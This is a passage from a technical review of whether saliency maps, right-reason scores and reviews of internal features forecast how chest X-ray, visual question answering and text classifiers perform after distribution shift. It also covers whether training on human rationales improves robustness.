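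*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) shows that a heatmap's overlap with radiologists' boxes can improve while the classifier stays the same. Its method, PACE, multiplies the classifier's heatmap by a second signal that responds to unusual areas of the image and that the classifier never receives. PACE maps agreed better with the boxes when the required overlap was loose. But in all three network designs and in every run, they agreed less with how covering parts of the image affected the classifier's output. A developer who switched to PACE maps could therefore get a better review score for an unchanged model.

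### COVID-19 networks that see only the chest

A more direct way to stop a network from using the edges of an X-ray is to crop them out. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues tested this in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection* (2024). They trained ten published network designs on 20,515 X-rays from 25 British hospitals and tested them on X-rays from outside hospitals, 11,204 from Leeds and 852 from Granada in Spain. They then retrained three of the best designs on images cropped to a rectangle around the lungs.

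Cropping did not improve performance overall. The cropped versions did slightly worse in Leeds, where the AUC of the best design, Xception, fell from 0.78 to 0.77. In Granada, two of the three cropped versions did slightly better. On patients with other kinds of pneumonia, the cropped version of Xception had an error rate of 51%, compared with 40% for the full-image version.

Harkness and colleagues suggest that cropping removed shortcuts, such as annotations on the X-rays, that still worked in Leeds. If so, networks that rely on the right region could do slightly worse at a similar hospital and slightly better at a very different one. But the providers of the Granada images had already cropped them, which may have favored networks trained on cropped images. Granada also counted a patient as positive only if the test was within 24 hours of the X-ray, while the British window ran from 14 days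 before the X-ray to 28 days after it. This difference in labeling may explain part of the drop in Granada.

The team inspected Xception's saliency maps for Leeds patients whom the model had correctly identified as positive. Grad-CAM highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. A finer-grained gradient method also highlighted tubes, wires and annotations. These maps are all from after the shift, and the team judged them by eye without computing an overlap score, so the study doesn't measure whether better maps went with better accuracy.

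AUC on held-back X-rays from the training hospitals is a useful benchmark for any map score. Across the ten designs, its average correlates at 0.94 with AUC in Leeds and at 0.76 with AUC in Granada. A developer could have picked the best of these designs for either hospital from ID results alone. A map score could have improved the prediction only a little in Leeds and somewhat more in Granada. In the reversed heart task, ID accuracy did not help predict accuracy after the shift, so a good map score could have added a great deal.

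### Mask-supervised networks from 2026

Recent work on training with masks reports both better maps and better accuracy. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a second network that learns to tell a classifier's heatmaps from outlines of the lungs. The classifier learns to produce heatmaps that the second network classifies as outlines. The team applied this method to nine network designs that sort X-rays into COVID-19, other lung opacity, viral pneumonia and normal.

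The share of attribution heat inside the lungs and the F1 score both improved in all nine models. F1 combines the share of positive calls that are correct with the share of cases found. For DenseNet-121, a widely used image network, the share of heat inside the lungs rose from 67.5% to 73.0%, and F1 rose from 0.898 to 0.926.

Two months later, *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaced the second network with a penalty that applies when more heat falls outside the lungs than inside. It also penalized the model for relying much more on one of texture, shape and brightness than on the others. DenseNet-121's F1 score rose from 0.899 to 0.931, and the share of heat inside the lungs rose from 90.4% to 93.6%.

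These absolute shares deserve little weight because the two papers report different lung shares for the ordinary DenseNet-121, 67.5% and 90.4%. Both papers use the same dataset and formula, and their counts of the model's right and wrong predictions are identical.

Neither paper tests a network at another hospital, so neither provides evidence about accuracy after a shift. Even the in-distribution results may overstate accuracy, because the team enlarged the smaller classes with rotated, flipped and blurred copies before splitting the data into training and test sets. Altered copies of the same X-ray could therefore have ended up in both sets.

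The papers also don't measure the association between the two improvements. In a rough check using the June results, lung share and F1 score correlate at only about 0.3 across the nine designs with ordinary training. The designs with the most heat in the lungs were therefore often not the most accurate, even on familiar data. Batchuluun and colleagues warn that concentrated heat doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and in some misclassified images the heat covered too small a part of the lung. In the later paper, they add that lung outlines don't ensure that a network uses evidence of the right disease.

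### Do maps reveal individual errors at a new hospital?

Maps might still help with single patients even if they can't be used to rank networks. Viviano and colleagues compared average maps for correct and incorrect predictions. They saw an obvious difference on the artificial images but none on real X-rays.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) measured this association on a much larger scale. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches) on NIH X-rays. They then tested both on 21,834 other NIH X-rays, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network checked every X-ray for up to 12 findings and flagged those it detected. Depending on the network and the hospital, 47% to 66% of the flags were wrong.

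Their map score, called anatomical enrichment, is the chest's share of the heat divided by its share of the image area. If the chest fills 55% of the image and receives 88% of the heat, the enrichment is 1.6. Evenly spread heat gives 1. The team then calculated the AUC for telling correct flags from wrong ones, both for this score and for the network's confidence, measured as the distance between its output and the threshold for flagging.

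Chapagai and colleagues also built an error detector that used the network's confidence and the agreement between its predictions on the X-ray and a mirrored copy. They fitted it on NIH patients, with and without enrichment, and applied it unchanged at the other hospitals. The table gives the AUCs for DenseNet-121 with Grad-CAM maps.

| Hospital | Enrichment alone | Confidence alone | Change in the detector from adding enrichment |
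|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

At NIH and Stanford, the maps for correct and wrong flags were equally plausible. The heat was usually on the chest in both cases, since a network that falsely detects a lesion also places it in the chest. In Hanoi, higher enrichment went with correct flags. But the detector had learned at NIH to treat higher enrichment as a slight sign of error, so enrichment shifted its predictions in the wrong direction in Hanoi. For the vision transformer, adding enrichment made almost no difference at any hospital.

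The team computed the maps on each new patient's X-ray after the shift but fixed the rule for interpreting them beforehand, so the study is a fair test of whether an error check calibrated before release still works at a new hospital. When the team recalibrated the detector with local labels, enrichment still didn't help identify wrong flags. It did help identify findings the networks had missed, by 0.02 to 0.05 in three of the four combinations of network and outside hospital.

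Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of the reversal to the mix of findings. Some findings produce more concentrated heat maps than others, and the networks flagged different findings at each hospital. When each finding was analyzed separately, enrichment was close to chance at both NIH and Hanoi. Differences in labeling may also have contributed. Five radiologists agreed on the Hanoi labels, but software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so some NIH flags counted as wrong were probably right.

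Enrichment is a lenient score because it counts any heat on the chest, even far from the lesion. A stricter measure might do better, but Chapagai and colleagues cite work by Zain and colleagues that compared saliency maps with radiologists' boxes on the Hanoi data and also concluded that overlap is not evidence of a correct diagnosis.

The study includes too few networks to test the ranking claim, but changes in the maps did not match changes in AUC from one hospital to the next. For DenseNet-121, the heat became less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi. The average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, where the cleaner labels probably helped. The two starting values differ because each covers only the findings shared with that hospital. Mamun and colleagues found the reverse mismatch on external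 data, where the heat inside the lungs stayed largely stable while the networks' probabilities became less accurate.

The most serious failure at Stanford was that DenseNet-121 detected fewer than 1% of edema cases, compared with 42% at NIH. This had little to do with which parts of the X-rays the network relied on. It still ranked patients with edema above those without it reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.83, but its outputs had shifted relative to the threshold chosen at NIH. Chapagai and colleagues recommend choosing new thresholds from a local sample of labeled X-rays before using such a network at another hospital.

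## Visual question answering: do right-reason scores forecast accuracy on shifted data?

On chest X-rays, models with better explanation maps were not reliably more accurate after a shift, but the researchers made those maps from the shifted images. Ying and colleagues instead scored about 100 visual question answering (VQA) models on in-distribution (ID) data, as a reviewer would have to do before a shift, then checked whether the scores predicted accuracy on out-of-distribution (OOD) data.

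A VQA model receives a picture and a question, such as "What color is the cube?", and picks an answer from a fixed list. The models here were UpDn (2018) and LXMERT (2019). Instead of raw pixels, both use 15 or 36 boxes that an object detector finds in the picture, each described by a list of numbers. An explanation therefore gives each box a score, and a human rationale is a set of boxes.

The rationales came with three datasets. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes with exact outlines of the relevant objects. GQA pairs photographs with questions that software generated from a description of each scene, so the relevant objects are known. For VQA-HAT, people answered questions about blurred photographs while software recorded which parts they sharpened with the mouse.

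### Three right-reason scores

Suppose a picture shows a red cube, a blue ball and a green cylinder, and a person has marked the cube as the evidence for the question above. Ying and colleagues hide a box from the model by replacing its numbers with a list of −1s. Their three scores come from hiding different boxes:

- **Sufficiency** is the model's accuracy when it sees only the marked boxes. With the ball and the cylinder hidden, it should still answer "red".
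- **Invariance** is how often the answer stays the same when some unmarked boxes come back. The team compares the answer for the cube alone with the answers for three versions that also contain a random selection of other objects. If two of the three match, the score for this question is 2/3.
- **Uncertainty** is the model's average confidence when it sees only unmarked boxes. With the cube hidden, a model that answers "blue" with 90% confidence does badly, so lower is better.

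In symbols, $x_e$ is the input with only the marked boxes, $x_{e \cup u}$ adds random unmarked ones, $x_{\bar e}$ has only unmarked ones, $\hat y$ is the model's answer and $y$ is the correct one:

$$\text{Suff} = P\big(\hat y(x_e) = y\big) \qquad \text{Inv} = P\big(\hat y(x_e) = \hat y(x_{e \cup u})\big) \qquad \text{Unc} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_k p(k \mid x_{\bar e})\big]$$

These scores measure what the model does when evidence is removed, so they don't need attribution maps, which can be unfaithful. The team also scored ordinary explanations for faithfulness and for plausibility, which it measured as the rank correlation between the model's and the person's box scores.

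### How the questions shifted

To create a shift, the team grouped questions by their first few words. They split each group 80/20 between the ID and OOD sets, choosing at random which set got the larger share. For example, if 10,000 questions start with "what color" and 10,000 start with "how many", the ID set might get 8,000 color questions and 2,000 counting questions, leaving 2,000 and 8,000 for the OOD set. A habit that led the model to correct answers in training will therefore do so less often on the OOD set.

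On CLEVR-XAI, UpDn's accuracy fell from 71.4% on ID data to 36.8% on OOD data. The size of the drop depended heavily on how the dataset happened to be split. In three more splits of the same dataset, ID accuracy was always between 69% and 70%, but OOD accuracy was 50%, 58% and 59%.

The team chose its models using ID data only, as a developer would have to.

### The forecast

For each forecast, the team fitted a statistical model on 90 of the UpDn models to predict OOD accuracy from the ID scores, and tested it on the other 10. They repeated this 10,000 times with different splits. They did the same in three other settings, each with 40 models for fitting and 5 for testing. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual OOD accuracy for the held-out models.

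| Measured on ID data | UpDn, CLEVR-XAI | UpDn, VQA-HAT | UpDn, GQA | LXMERT, CLEVR-XAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency alone | 0.333 | 0.627 | 0.584 | 0.553 |
| Invariance alone | 0.157 | 0.148 | 0.526 | 0.160 |
| Uncertainty alone | 0.021 | 0.530 | 0.459 | 0.024 |
| ID accuracy alone | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.859 | 0.898 |
| ID accuracy and the three right-reason scores | 0.852 | 0.846 | 0.875 | 0.859 |
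| ID accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness | 0.861 | 0.847 | 0.873 | 0.883 |
| ID accuracy and average confidence | 0.907 | 0.866 | 0.876 | 0.858 |

In-distribution (ID) accuracy predicted accuracy on shifted data far better than any right-reason score did. Using the three scores alongside ID accuracy made the forecast slightly worse in three settings and slightly better on GQA. Plausibility and faithfulness, which are closer to what a reviewer of heatmaps would look at, did no better. The model's average confidence, which takes no extra computation, was more useful than either for UpDn, but not for LXMERT.

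Extra information can make a forecast worse on new models even when it improves the fit. On the 90 models used for fitting, adding the right-reason scores raised the correlation from 0.870 to 0.874. Adding a score never worsens the fit on those models, because the fitting procedure can give a useless score a weight of zero. But across 90 models, two unrelated quantities typically show a correlation of about 0.1 in either direction by chance. The procedure gives weight to this chance correlation, which doesn't carry over to the next 10 models, so the forecast gets noisier. The problem grows with more scores and fewer models. With every available score on VQA-HAT, the correlation was 0.965 in the models used for fitting and 0.816 in the others.

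For this kind of shift, the results support Ying and colleagues' doubts about right-reason scores, but many of the models had been trained in ways that directly raise or lower those scores. Training UpDn on randomly hidden boxes, without human marks, raised its sufficiency from 48.8% to 73.6%, but its OOD accuracy only from 36.8% to 39.1%. Models trained to be uncertain without evidence had a sufficiency of 10.8% and still outperformed ordinarily trained models on OOD data. So the scores partly measure whether a model has been trained on inputs with hidden boxes. They might be more informative among models not trained on such inputs.

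The high correlation for ID accuracy is also of limited use to an approver, who can use it to pick the better of two models but not to predict how far either model's accuracy will fall. A developer who knew only that UpDn scored about 70% on CLEVR-XAI could not have known whether to expect 37% or 59% after the shift.

### Plausible explanations of single answers

Averaged over a whole model, plausibility was barely correlated with accuracy on CLEVR-XAI (0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19). The pattern was much clearer for individual answers. The team pooled 4 million predictions from the UpDn models and sorted them by how faithful their explanations were. They measured this by keeping or hiding the highest-ranked boxes in each explanation and recording how the model's confidence changed.

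Among highly faithful explanations, the fitted probability that an answer was correct rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible explanations to about 90% for the most plausible. Among unfaithful explanations, plausibility made essentially no difference. The pattern was the same on ID and OOD data and held, sometimes more weakly, for the other datasets and for LXMERT.

This fits the common-sense view that a model tends to be right when it uses the right evidence. It also explains why the averages are uninformative. In the models with the lowest average plausibility, implausible explanations were often unfaithful too, and many of the answers they explained were correct. In models with medium plausibility, 85% of the implausible explanations were highly faithful, and the answers those faithful ones explained tended to be wrong. The two effects roughly cancel in comparisons between whole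 models.

A reviewer should therefore test whether an explanation is faithful before crediting it for being plausible. The result is harder to use after release, because a person must mark the evidence in each new picture to measure plausibility, and that person could usually answer the question directly.

### Training on random regions

If relying on the right image regions makes a model more accurate, then training it to use the regions people marked should help more than training it to use arbitrary ones. Shrestha and colleagues made this comparison on VQA-CPv2, the standard dataset in which the mix of answers changes between training and test. They used two published methods, HINT and SCR, which train UpDn's input gradients to favor the regions people consider important.

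With ordinary training, UpDn scored 40.1% on the shifted test. Training with human regions raised its accuracy to 48.2% for HINT and 49.1% for SCR. Inverting the human importance scores, so that the models learned to favor irrelevant regions, gave 48.0% for HINT and 49.2% for SCR. Using random regions, redrawn on every pass through the data, gave 48.1% and 49.2%. The versions of each method also got mostly the same questions right, agreeing on about 90% of them.

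Shrestha and colleagues then dropped the regions and added a penalty that pushes the score of every possible answer toward zero, whether it is correct or not. Applied to just 1% of the training questions, this penalty reached 48.9% accuracy. All of these methods lowered accuracy on the training data, and they also lowered test accuracy on a dataset without a shift. They most likely worked by making the model rely less on how common each answer was in training, which helps only when the common answers change. Even after training on human regions, at most 30% of the correct answers depended mainly on a relevant part of the picture.

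Ying and colleagues used the same control on their own method, VISFIS, which trains a model on all three right-reason scores and on agreement with human box scores. On CLEVR-XAI, VISFIS raised UpDn's OOD accuracy from 36.8% with ordinary training to 43.8%. With random regions instead of human-marked ones, accuracy was only 33.3%, so the gain depended on the human marks.

That comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit. Part of VISFIS hides all unmarked boxes and trains the model to give the correct answer anyway. If the marks are random and stay fixed throughout training, the model keeps training on pictures without the cube, which can only harm it. When the team randomized one part of the method at a time, randomizing this part lowered accuracy the most, to 36.7%. Randomizing the penalty on attributions outside the marked boxes did no harm (44.2%). A fairer baseline is training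 with a fresh random selection of hidden boxes each time, which reached 39.1%. Compared with that baseline, human marks raise accuracy by 4.7 points.

### Correct answers without the right evidence

Right-reason scores can forecast accuracy on shifted data only if answering correctly there requires the right reasons. Changing the mix of questions may not create that requirement, because a model could succeed or fail on the new mix for reasons unrelated to the picture.

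Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023) developed a stricter score in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*. They count an answer as well grounded if the model gives the same answer when it sees only the relevant objects and a different one when it sees only the irrelevant objects. On Ying and colleagues' GQA data, UpDn's accuracy fell after the shift from 57% to 44% on well-grounded questions and from 53% to 30% on the others. The gap between the two groups grew from 4 points to 14, so poor grounding hurts accuracy more after a shift. But the team measured grounding on the shifted questions, so this result doesn't show that a score taken before the shift would forecast accuracy after it. Across models, better grounding often didn't come with higher OOD accuracy. UpDn trained with VISFIS had good grounding on 25% of ID questions and an OOD accuracy of 33%, while a modular network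 called MMN had 19% and 36%.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, found that right-reason scores are only loosely related to accuracy on shifted data because models can answer correctly with poor grounding. In four OOD tests that change the mix of questions or answers, models did so on 28% to 40% of the questions. On a larger version of the GQA split, two thirds of UpDn's correct answers had poor grounding.

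The score probably exaggerates the problem. A model that sees only irrelevant objects and guesses "no" will often match its original answer to a yes-or-no question, and the original answer is then counted as poorly grounded. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024), by the same two researchers, also found that the object detector had captured all the necessary information for only about a quarter of GQA test questions. No model could have used the right evidence for the rest, so right-reason scores on GQA are noisy. But the scores also did poorly on CLEVR-XAI, which has much cleaner annotations.

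Reich and Schultz then built a shifted test that does require the picture. They took questions whose answer is an object's name, such as "cat", kept the question, and changed the object in the model's input to a dog, a bird or another animal. They tested five models, then tested four of them again after training them on inputs with missing or misidentified objects corrected.

| Model | ID accuracy | Well-grounded answers, ID | Accuracy after the change |
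|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 42.0% | 30.8% | 13.8% |
| MAC | 40.4% | 31.6% | 15.8% |
| UpDn | 40.1% | 34.0% | 16.3% |
| MMN | 43.1% | 40.1% | 21.1% |
| LXMERT, corrected inputs | 42.2% | 41.4% | 58.7% |
| MAC, corrected inputs | 40.8% | 42.8% | 63.9% |
| UpDn, corrected inputs | 41.7% | 42.9% | 64.4% |
| MMN, corrected inputs | 43.8% | 43.7% | 59.9% |
| VLR, a rule-based system | 39.1% | 47.2% | 81.2% |

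Reich and Schultz present these results as a check on their new test, but the results also show how well grounding scores forecast accuracy, since the scores in the table come from the unchanged pictures. Across the nine models, those scores correlate at 0.92 with accuracy after the change, while ID accuracy correlates at −0.11. VLR had the lowest ID accuracy but by far the highest accuracy after the change.

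This is the reverse of what Ying and colleagues found, and the type of shift seems to be the main reason. The score measures whether an answer depends on the relevant object, and the test changes that same object, so a close link between the score and accuracy on the test is almost guaranteed. The study also covered only nine models, in two clusters, and their inputs were word-based descriptions of objects instead of real images. But a reviewer who expects the relevant evidence to vary after release has some reason to measure whether the model uses it. If the mix of questions is what changes, ID accuracy is the better predictor.

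### Multimodal models in 2025 and 2026

The older tests no longer work as shifts for many newer models. In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) trained PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on the dataset from which VQA-CP draws its questions. The model scored 86% on both that dataset and VQA-CP. Its accuracy fell to 79% on reworded questions, 69% on pictures edited so that the correct answer changed, and 23% on users' own photographs, many of poor quality. On out-of-distribution examples, the model's attention from the question to the image increased, which the team interprets as a possible sign of shortcuts. More attention to the image is therefore not a reliable sign of better reasoning.

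Models with similar accuracy can still differ widely in how they use images. In *Benchmarking Answer-Grounding Consistency in Remote Sensing Visual Question Answering* (2026), InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B both answered about 77% of questions about aerial and satellite images correctly. The regions InternVL3-8B marked supported its answers 51% of the time, compared with 80% for Qwen3-VL-8B. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes two versions of a medical model that both scored 63%, one of which still scored 51% when the images were blank. In *VIGOR*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) compared open models' internal evidence for concepts such as "traffic light" with outlines of the right regions. In the best model, the point with the strongest evidence fell inside the outline 39% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. None of the three studies measured accuracy after a shift.

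In newer models, an individual answer is still more likely to be correct when the evidence behind it is correct, but the link is weak. *Trace, Verify, and Correct* (2026) reports that InternVL3.5-8B was right 51% of the time when the picture supported every spatial claim in its reasoning and 34% when the picture contradicted at least one. *PhysAlign* (2026) tested ten models on physics problems with images, and all of them identified the relevant evidence more accurately on problems they solved than on problems they got wrong. But even on the problems it got wrong, Gemini-3.8-flash identified the evidence correctly 92% of the time.

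A model can attend to the right evidence and still answer incorrectly. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested models on altered versions of familiar things, such as animals with an extra or missing leg. Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the right details but often gave the answer that would be correct for the normal version. A reviewer looking at attention maps for ordinary animals would have seen attention on the right region and a correct answer.

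Only one of these recent studies measured explanations on ID data and used them to forecast OOD accuracy. In *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, all released in 2024 or earlier, to reason step by step about videos and navigation tasks. Object detectors and other software measured the share of claims in each step that matched the visual input. Across the models and three benchmarks, this share correlated at 0.83 with performance on new objects, buildings and tasks, and at 0.68 after controlling for ID accuracy.

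The team calls this a behavioral law, but its own figures don't support so strong a claim. On the video benchmark, ID accuracy and the grounding score each correlate at 0.998 with OOD accuracy, so ID accuracy alone leaves less than 1% of the variation for the grounding score to explain. The team also reports that whenever two models were within one point in ID accuracy, the better-grounded one lost less accuracy after the shift. The only such pair on the video benchmark, Video-LLaVA and InternVL2-7B, contradicts this. InternVL2-7B had the higher grounding score but lost slightly more, 8.9 points against 8.6.

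## Does correcting a model's explanations make it more robust?

A developer who finds a model's explanations unconvincing can retrain the model until they improve, or remove the parts of the model that produce the bad ones. This kind of correction had mixed results for chest X-ray networks and VQA models. In one VQA experiment, training on random image regions helped as much as training on regions people had marked. Experiments on text and everyday photographs report larger gains. For each, it matters whether the gain depends on what people marked or whether some other constraint on training would have produced the same gain.

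### Adding explanations to the training objective

Most of these methods minimize a sum of two terms. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, write it as

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, \Phi(\hat{r}, \dot{r})$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, $\hat{r}$ is the importance scores that an explanation method gives to the words or pixels, and $\dot{r}$ is the human rationale, with 1 for marked parts and 0 for the rest. The function $\Phi$ measures the mismatch between $\hat{r}$ and $\dot{r}$, and $\lambda$ sets how much that mismatch counts.

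For example, suppose a person marks only "dull" in the review "a truly dull film", so the human rationale is (0, 0, 1, 0), and the model's scores are (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6). With the average absolute difference as $\Phi$, the mismatch is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.6)/4 = 0.375, and training will shift importance from "film" to "dull". Order loss is more lenient and only requires marked words to score higher than unmarked ones. It is (0.4/0.6 − 1)² = 0.11 here and drops to zero once "dull" scores as high as "film".

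If correcting a model's explanations during training raises its accuracy on shifted data, that supports the claim that the training improves robustness, but it does not show that reviewing explanations can predict behavior. Suppose, hypothetically, that ten ordinary models average 60% on shifted data and ten corrected models average 70%, but that within each group, models with better explanations are no more accurate. Across all 20 models, better explanations would still go with higher accuracy, because the corrected models have both. But a developer could learn from the explanations only how each model was trained, which the developer already knows.

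Correction can even make explanations less informative. A penalty on input gradients misses shortcuts whose effect has leveled off, like the metal marker, so training could produce a model that passes the review but still relies on such a shortcut.

### Highlighted words in text classifiers

Joshi and colleagues tested this kind of training on BigBird, a language model from 2020. For sentiment analysis, they trained it on short film reviews from the SST dataset and tested it on product reviews, restaurant reviews and long film reviews. For natural language inference, which is deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, they trained it on sentence pairs from e-SNLI and tested it on pairs from MNLI.

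They obtained importance scores by multiplying each input by its gradient, by using the attention weights in the model's last layer, or by using UNIREX, which trains an explainer to produce the scores. They combined each of these three methods with six measures of mismatch, including squared error, absolute error, order loss, cross-entropy and KL divergence. The table compares four of the 18 combinations with ordinary training. The inference scores are F1 and the others are accuracy, all in percent.

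| Training | Short film reviews (ID) | Products | Restaurants | Long film reviews | e-SNLI (ID) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Gradient, squared error | 94.3 | 90.6 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 79.0 | 54.2 |
| Gradient, absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Attention, KL divergence | 94.3 | 91.4 | 94.6 | 96.7 | 77.4 | 49.7 |
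| UNIREX, cross-entropy | 94.1 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 74.7 | 69.1 | 40.9 |

In-distribution accuracy on film reviews stayed between 93.8% and 94.9% for all 18 combinations, so it was little use for predicting which corrections would help and which would do harm. All six attention-based versions did better than ordinary training on every unseen dataset, but the UNIREX versions often did worse. Joshi and colleagues suggest this is because they trained the UNIREX explainer to match human marks but not to be faithful. An explainer can learn to highlight the right words without the classifier relying on them.

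The film-review figures are weaker evidence than they seem because each averages only three training runs. The ordinary model's accuracy on long reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across runs, as large as the best improvement. The worst combination had a standard deviation of 14.5 points, so its drop could also be due to chance. The rise on MNLI is stronger evidence, at about 2.7 times its standard error. But the team made 72 comparisons on unseen datasets, and three or four would count as significant even if the training had no effect.

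The MNLI figures for ordinary training and five of the six gradient-based versions are identical, including their standard deviations, to the accuracies reported for a different inference dataset, so at least one of the two columns probably contains copying errors. The attention and UNIREX versions don't have this problem. Across those 12 versions, F1 on e-SNLI correlates at 0.96 with F1 on MNLI, so a developer could have picked out the better corrections for inference with an ordinary ID test.

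The team also used contrast sets, in which people make small edits that change a sentence's meaning, such as "big dog" to "small dog". A model passes an item only if it gets the original and every edited version right. On film reviews, gradient-based training with absolute error raised the pass rate from 74% to 81%. On inference, most versions of gradient-based training raised accuracy on the edited sentences from 44% to about 52%, but the pass rate stayed around 16% or 17%.

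A third kind of test checks specific abilities, such as handling negation or typos, using sentences built from templates. The gradient-based versions failed these tests less often than the ordinary model, the UNIREX versions failed more often, and the attention-based versions had mixed results.

None of the paper's four research questions compares human marks with random ones. In the closest test to a control, the team replaced the marks on individual reviews with published lists of emotional words and treated every listed word as important. With gradients and absolute error, the lists gave 95.8% on long film reviews, compared with 95.5% for individual marks, and the results on product and restaurant reviews were also within half a point. A generic list worked about as well as a person's judgment of each review, without the work of marking each one. The lists still contain human knowledge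 about which words express sentiment, so this test can't establish whether arbitrary words would also have helped. In the template tests, only one of the versions trained on lists did better than the ordinary model.

Later work tried to make the learned explanations more faithful. *REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) trains the classifier and the explainer together. The explainer selects the most important words, and the training objective rewards selections that are enough for the right answer and whose removal makes the classifier less sure of it. The paper reports higher accuracy on both ID and OOD data, and more faithful and plausible explanations. Since the method rewards accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility at once, the gain in accuracy may not come from the human highlights.

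All of these corrections use only in-distribution data, so a developer could apply them before release. But the studies compare training methods, not individual models with better and worse explanations, so they do not test whether a model's explanations predict its behavior after a shift.

### Removing features that people judge irrelevant

In the experiment closest to an actual review, people inspected a model's internal features before a shift and removed the ones they objected to. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) call this method SHIFT in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They tested it on short professional biographies with a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small language model from 2023.

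In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could learn gender instead of profession. An accuracy test on similar data could not have shown which one it had learned. The test data contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

The researchers first used sparse autoencoders to break the model's activity down into features. They then estimated how much the classifier depended on each feature $a$ by comparing its error with the feature set to zero and its error with the feature left alone:

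$$\text{IE}(a; x) = m(x \mid a = 0) - m(x), \qquad m(x) = -\log P(\text{correct profession} \mid x)$$

If the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6 when a feature is off, the effect is ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. Running the model once for every feature would take too long, so the team approximated the effects with a form of integrated gradients.

This left 67 influential features. For each one, the researchers read the passages from a general text collection that activated it most strongly, and checked which words became more or less likely when they removed it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the task, including features that promote words associated with women. They set these 55 to zero, and in another version also retrained the classifier on the original biased data. The table gives results on the balanced biographies, in percent.

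| Classifier | Output matches profession | Output matches gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

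The first two columns imply that the original classifier was right about 99% of the time for male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of the time for female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT, these figures were about 93% and 85%. With retraining, the classifier was as accurate overall as one trained on balanced data, although the developers used no labeled examples of female professors or male nurses.

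The fourth and fifth rows are partial controls. For these, the team removed the 55 features or neurons that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced data, which a real reviewer wouldn't know. Removing the features chosen by human judgment worked as well as removing the features chosen this way, and better for the worst group. Removing 55 neurons helped much less, so the benefit did not come merely from disabling 55 parts of the model. The comparison doesn't include removing 55 of the 67 features at random, which would have tested the human judgments more directly.

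In this case, the explanations were right about the model before and after the repair. Most of the original classifier's influential features looked irrelevant, and it failed on the balanced data. After the repair, only features that people considered relevant remained, and the classifier did well. This result is encouraging for reviews of internal features, but it comes from a single classifier with a severe shortcut.

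Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT works even if people don't know in advance what the unwanted signal is. Their experiment doesn't test this, because the researchers who judged the features had built the gender shortcut into the data themselves. Unwarned reviewers did not clearly reject a faulty model in the 2022 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues. An unwarned reviewer might still find SHIFT easier than reading heatmaps, since a feature that responds to "she" and "her" is easy to name. The autoencoders also missed 1% to 15% of the variation in the model's activity, and a shortcut in that remainder would have no feature for a reviewer to judge.

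Two later papers repeated the procedure on the same biographies. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaced the general autoencoder with one specialized for rare concepts and reports that accuracy for the worst group rose a further 12.5%. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compared SHIFT with a faster method, CircuitLasso, on three language models. CircuitLasso was about as accurate with fewer features, and its output matched gender close to 50% of the time, as it should on balanced data. The approach therefore isn't limited to one tiny model, but the evidence still comes from a shortcut the researchers already knew about.

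### Moving a vision transformer's relevance map onto the object

Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, tried to stop image classifiers from relying on the background, which had led one to label a lemon on grass a golf ball. They took seven vision transformers already trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, and fine-tuned each on 1,500 images with the object outlined.

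The tuning objective has three terms:

$$L = 0.8\,(2 L_{\text{bg}} + 0.3 L_{\text{fg}}) + 0.2\, L_{\text{conf}}$$

The background term $L_{\text{bg}}$ penalizes relevance outside the object, and $L_{\text{fg}}$ penalizes low relevance inside it. The third term, $L_{\text{conf}}$, makes the model more confident in the class it already predicts. Chefer and colleagues explain that without a term like this, the relevance maps come to resemble the object outlines, but accuracy collapses.

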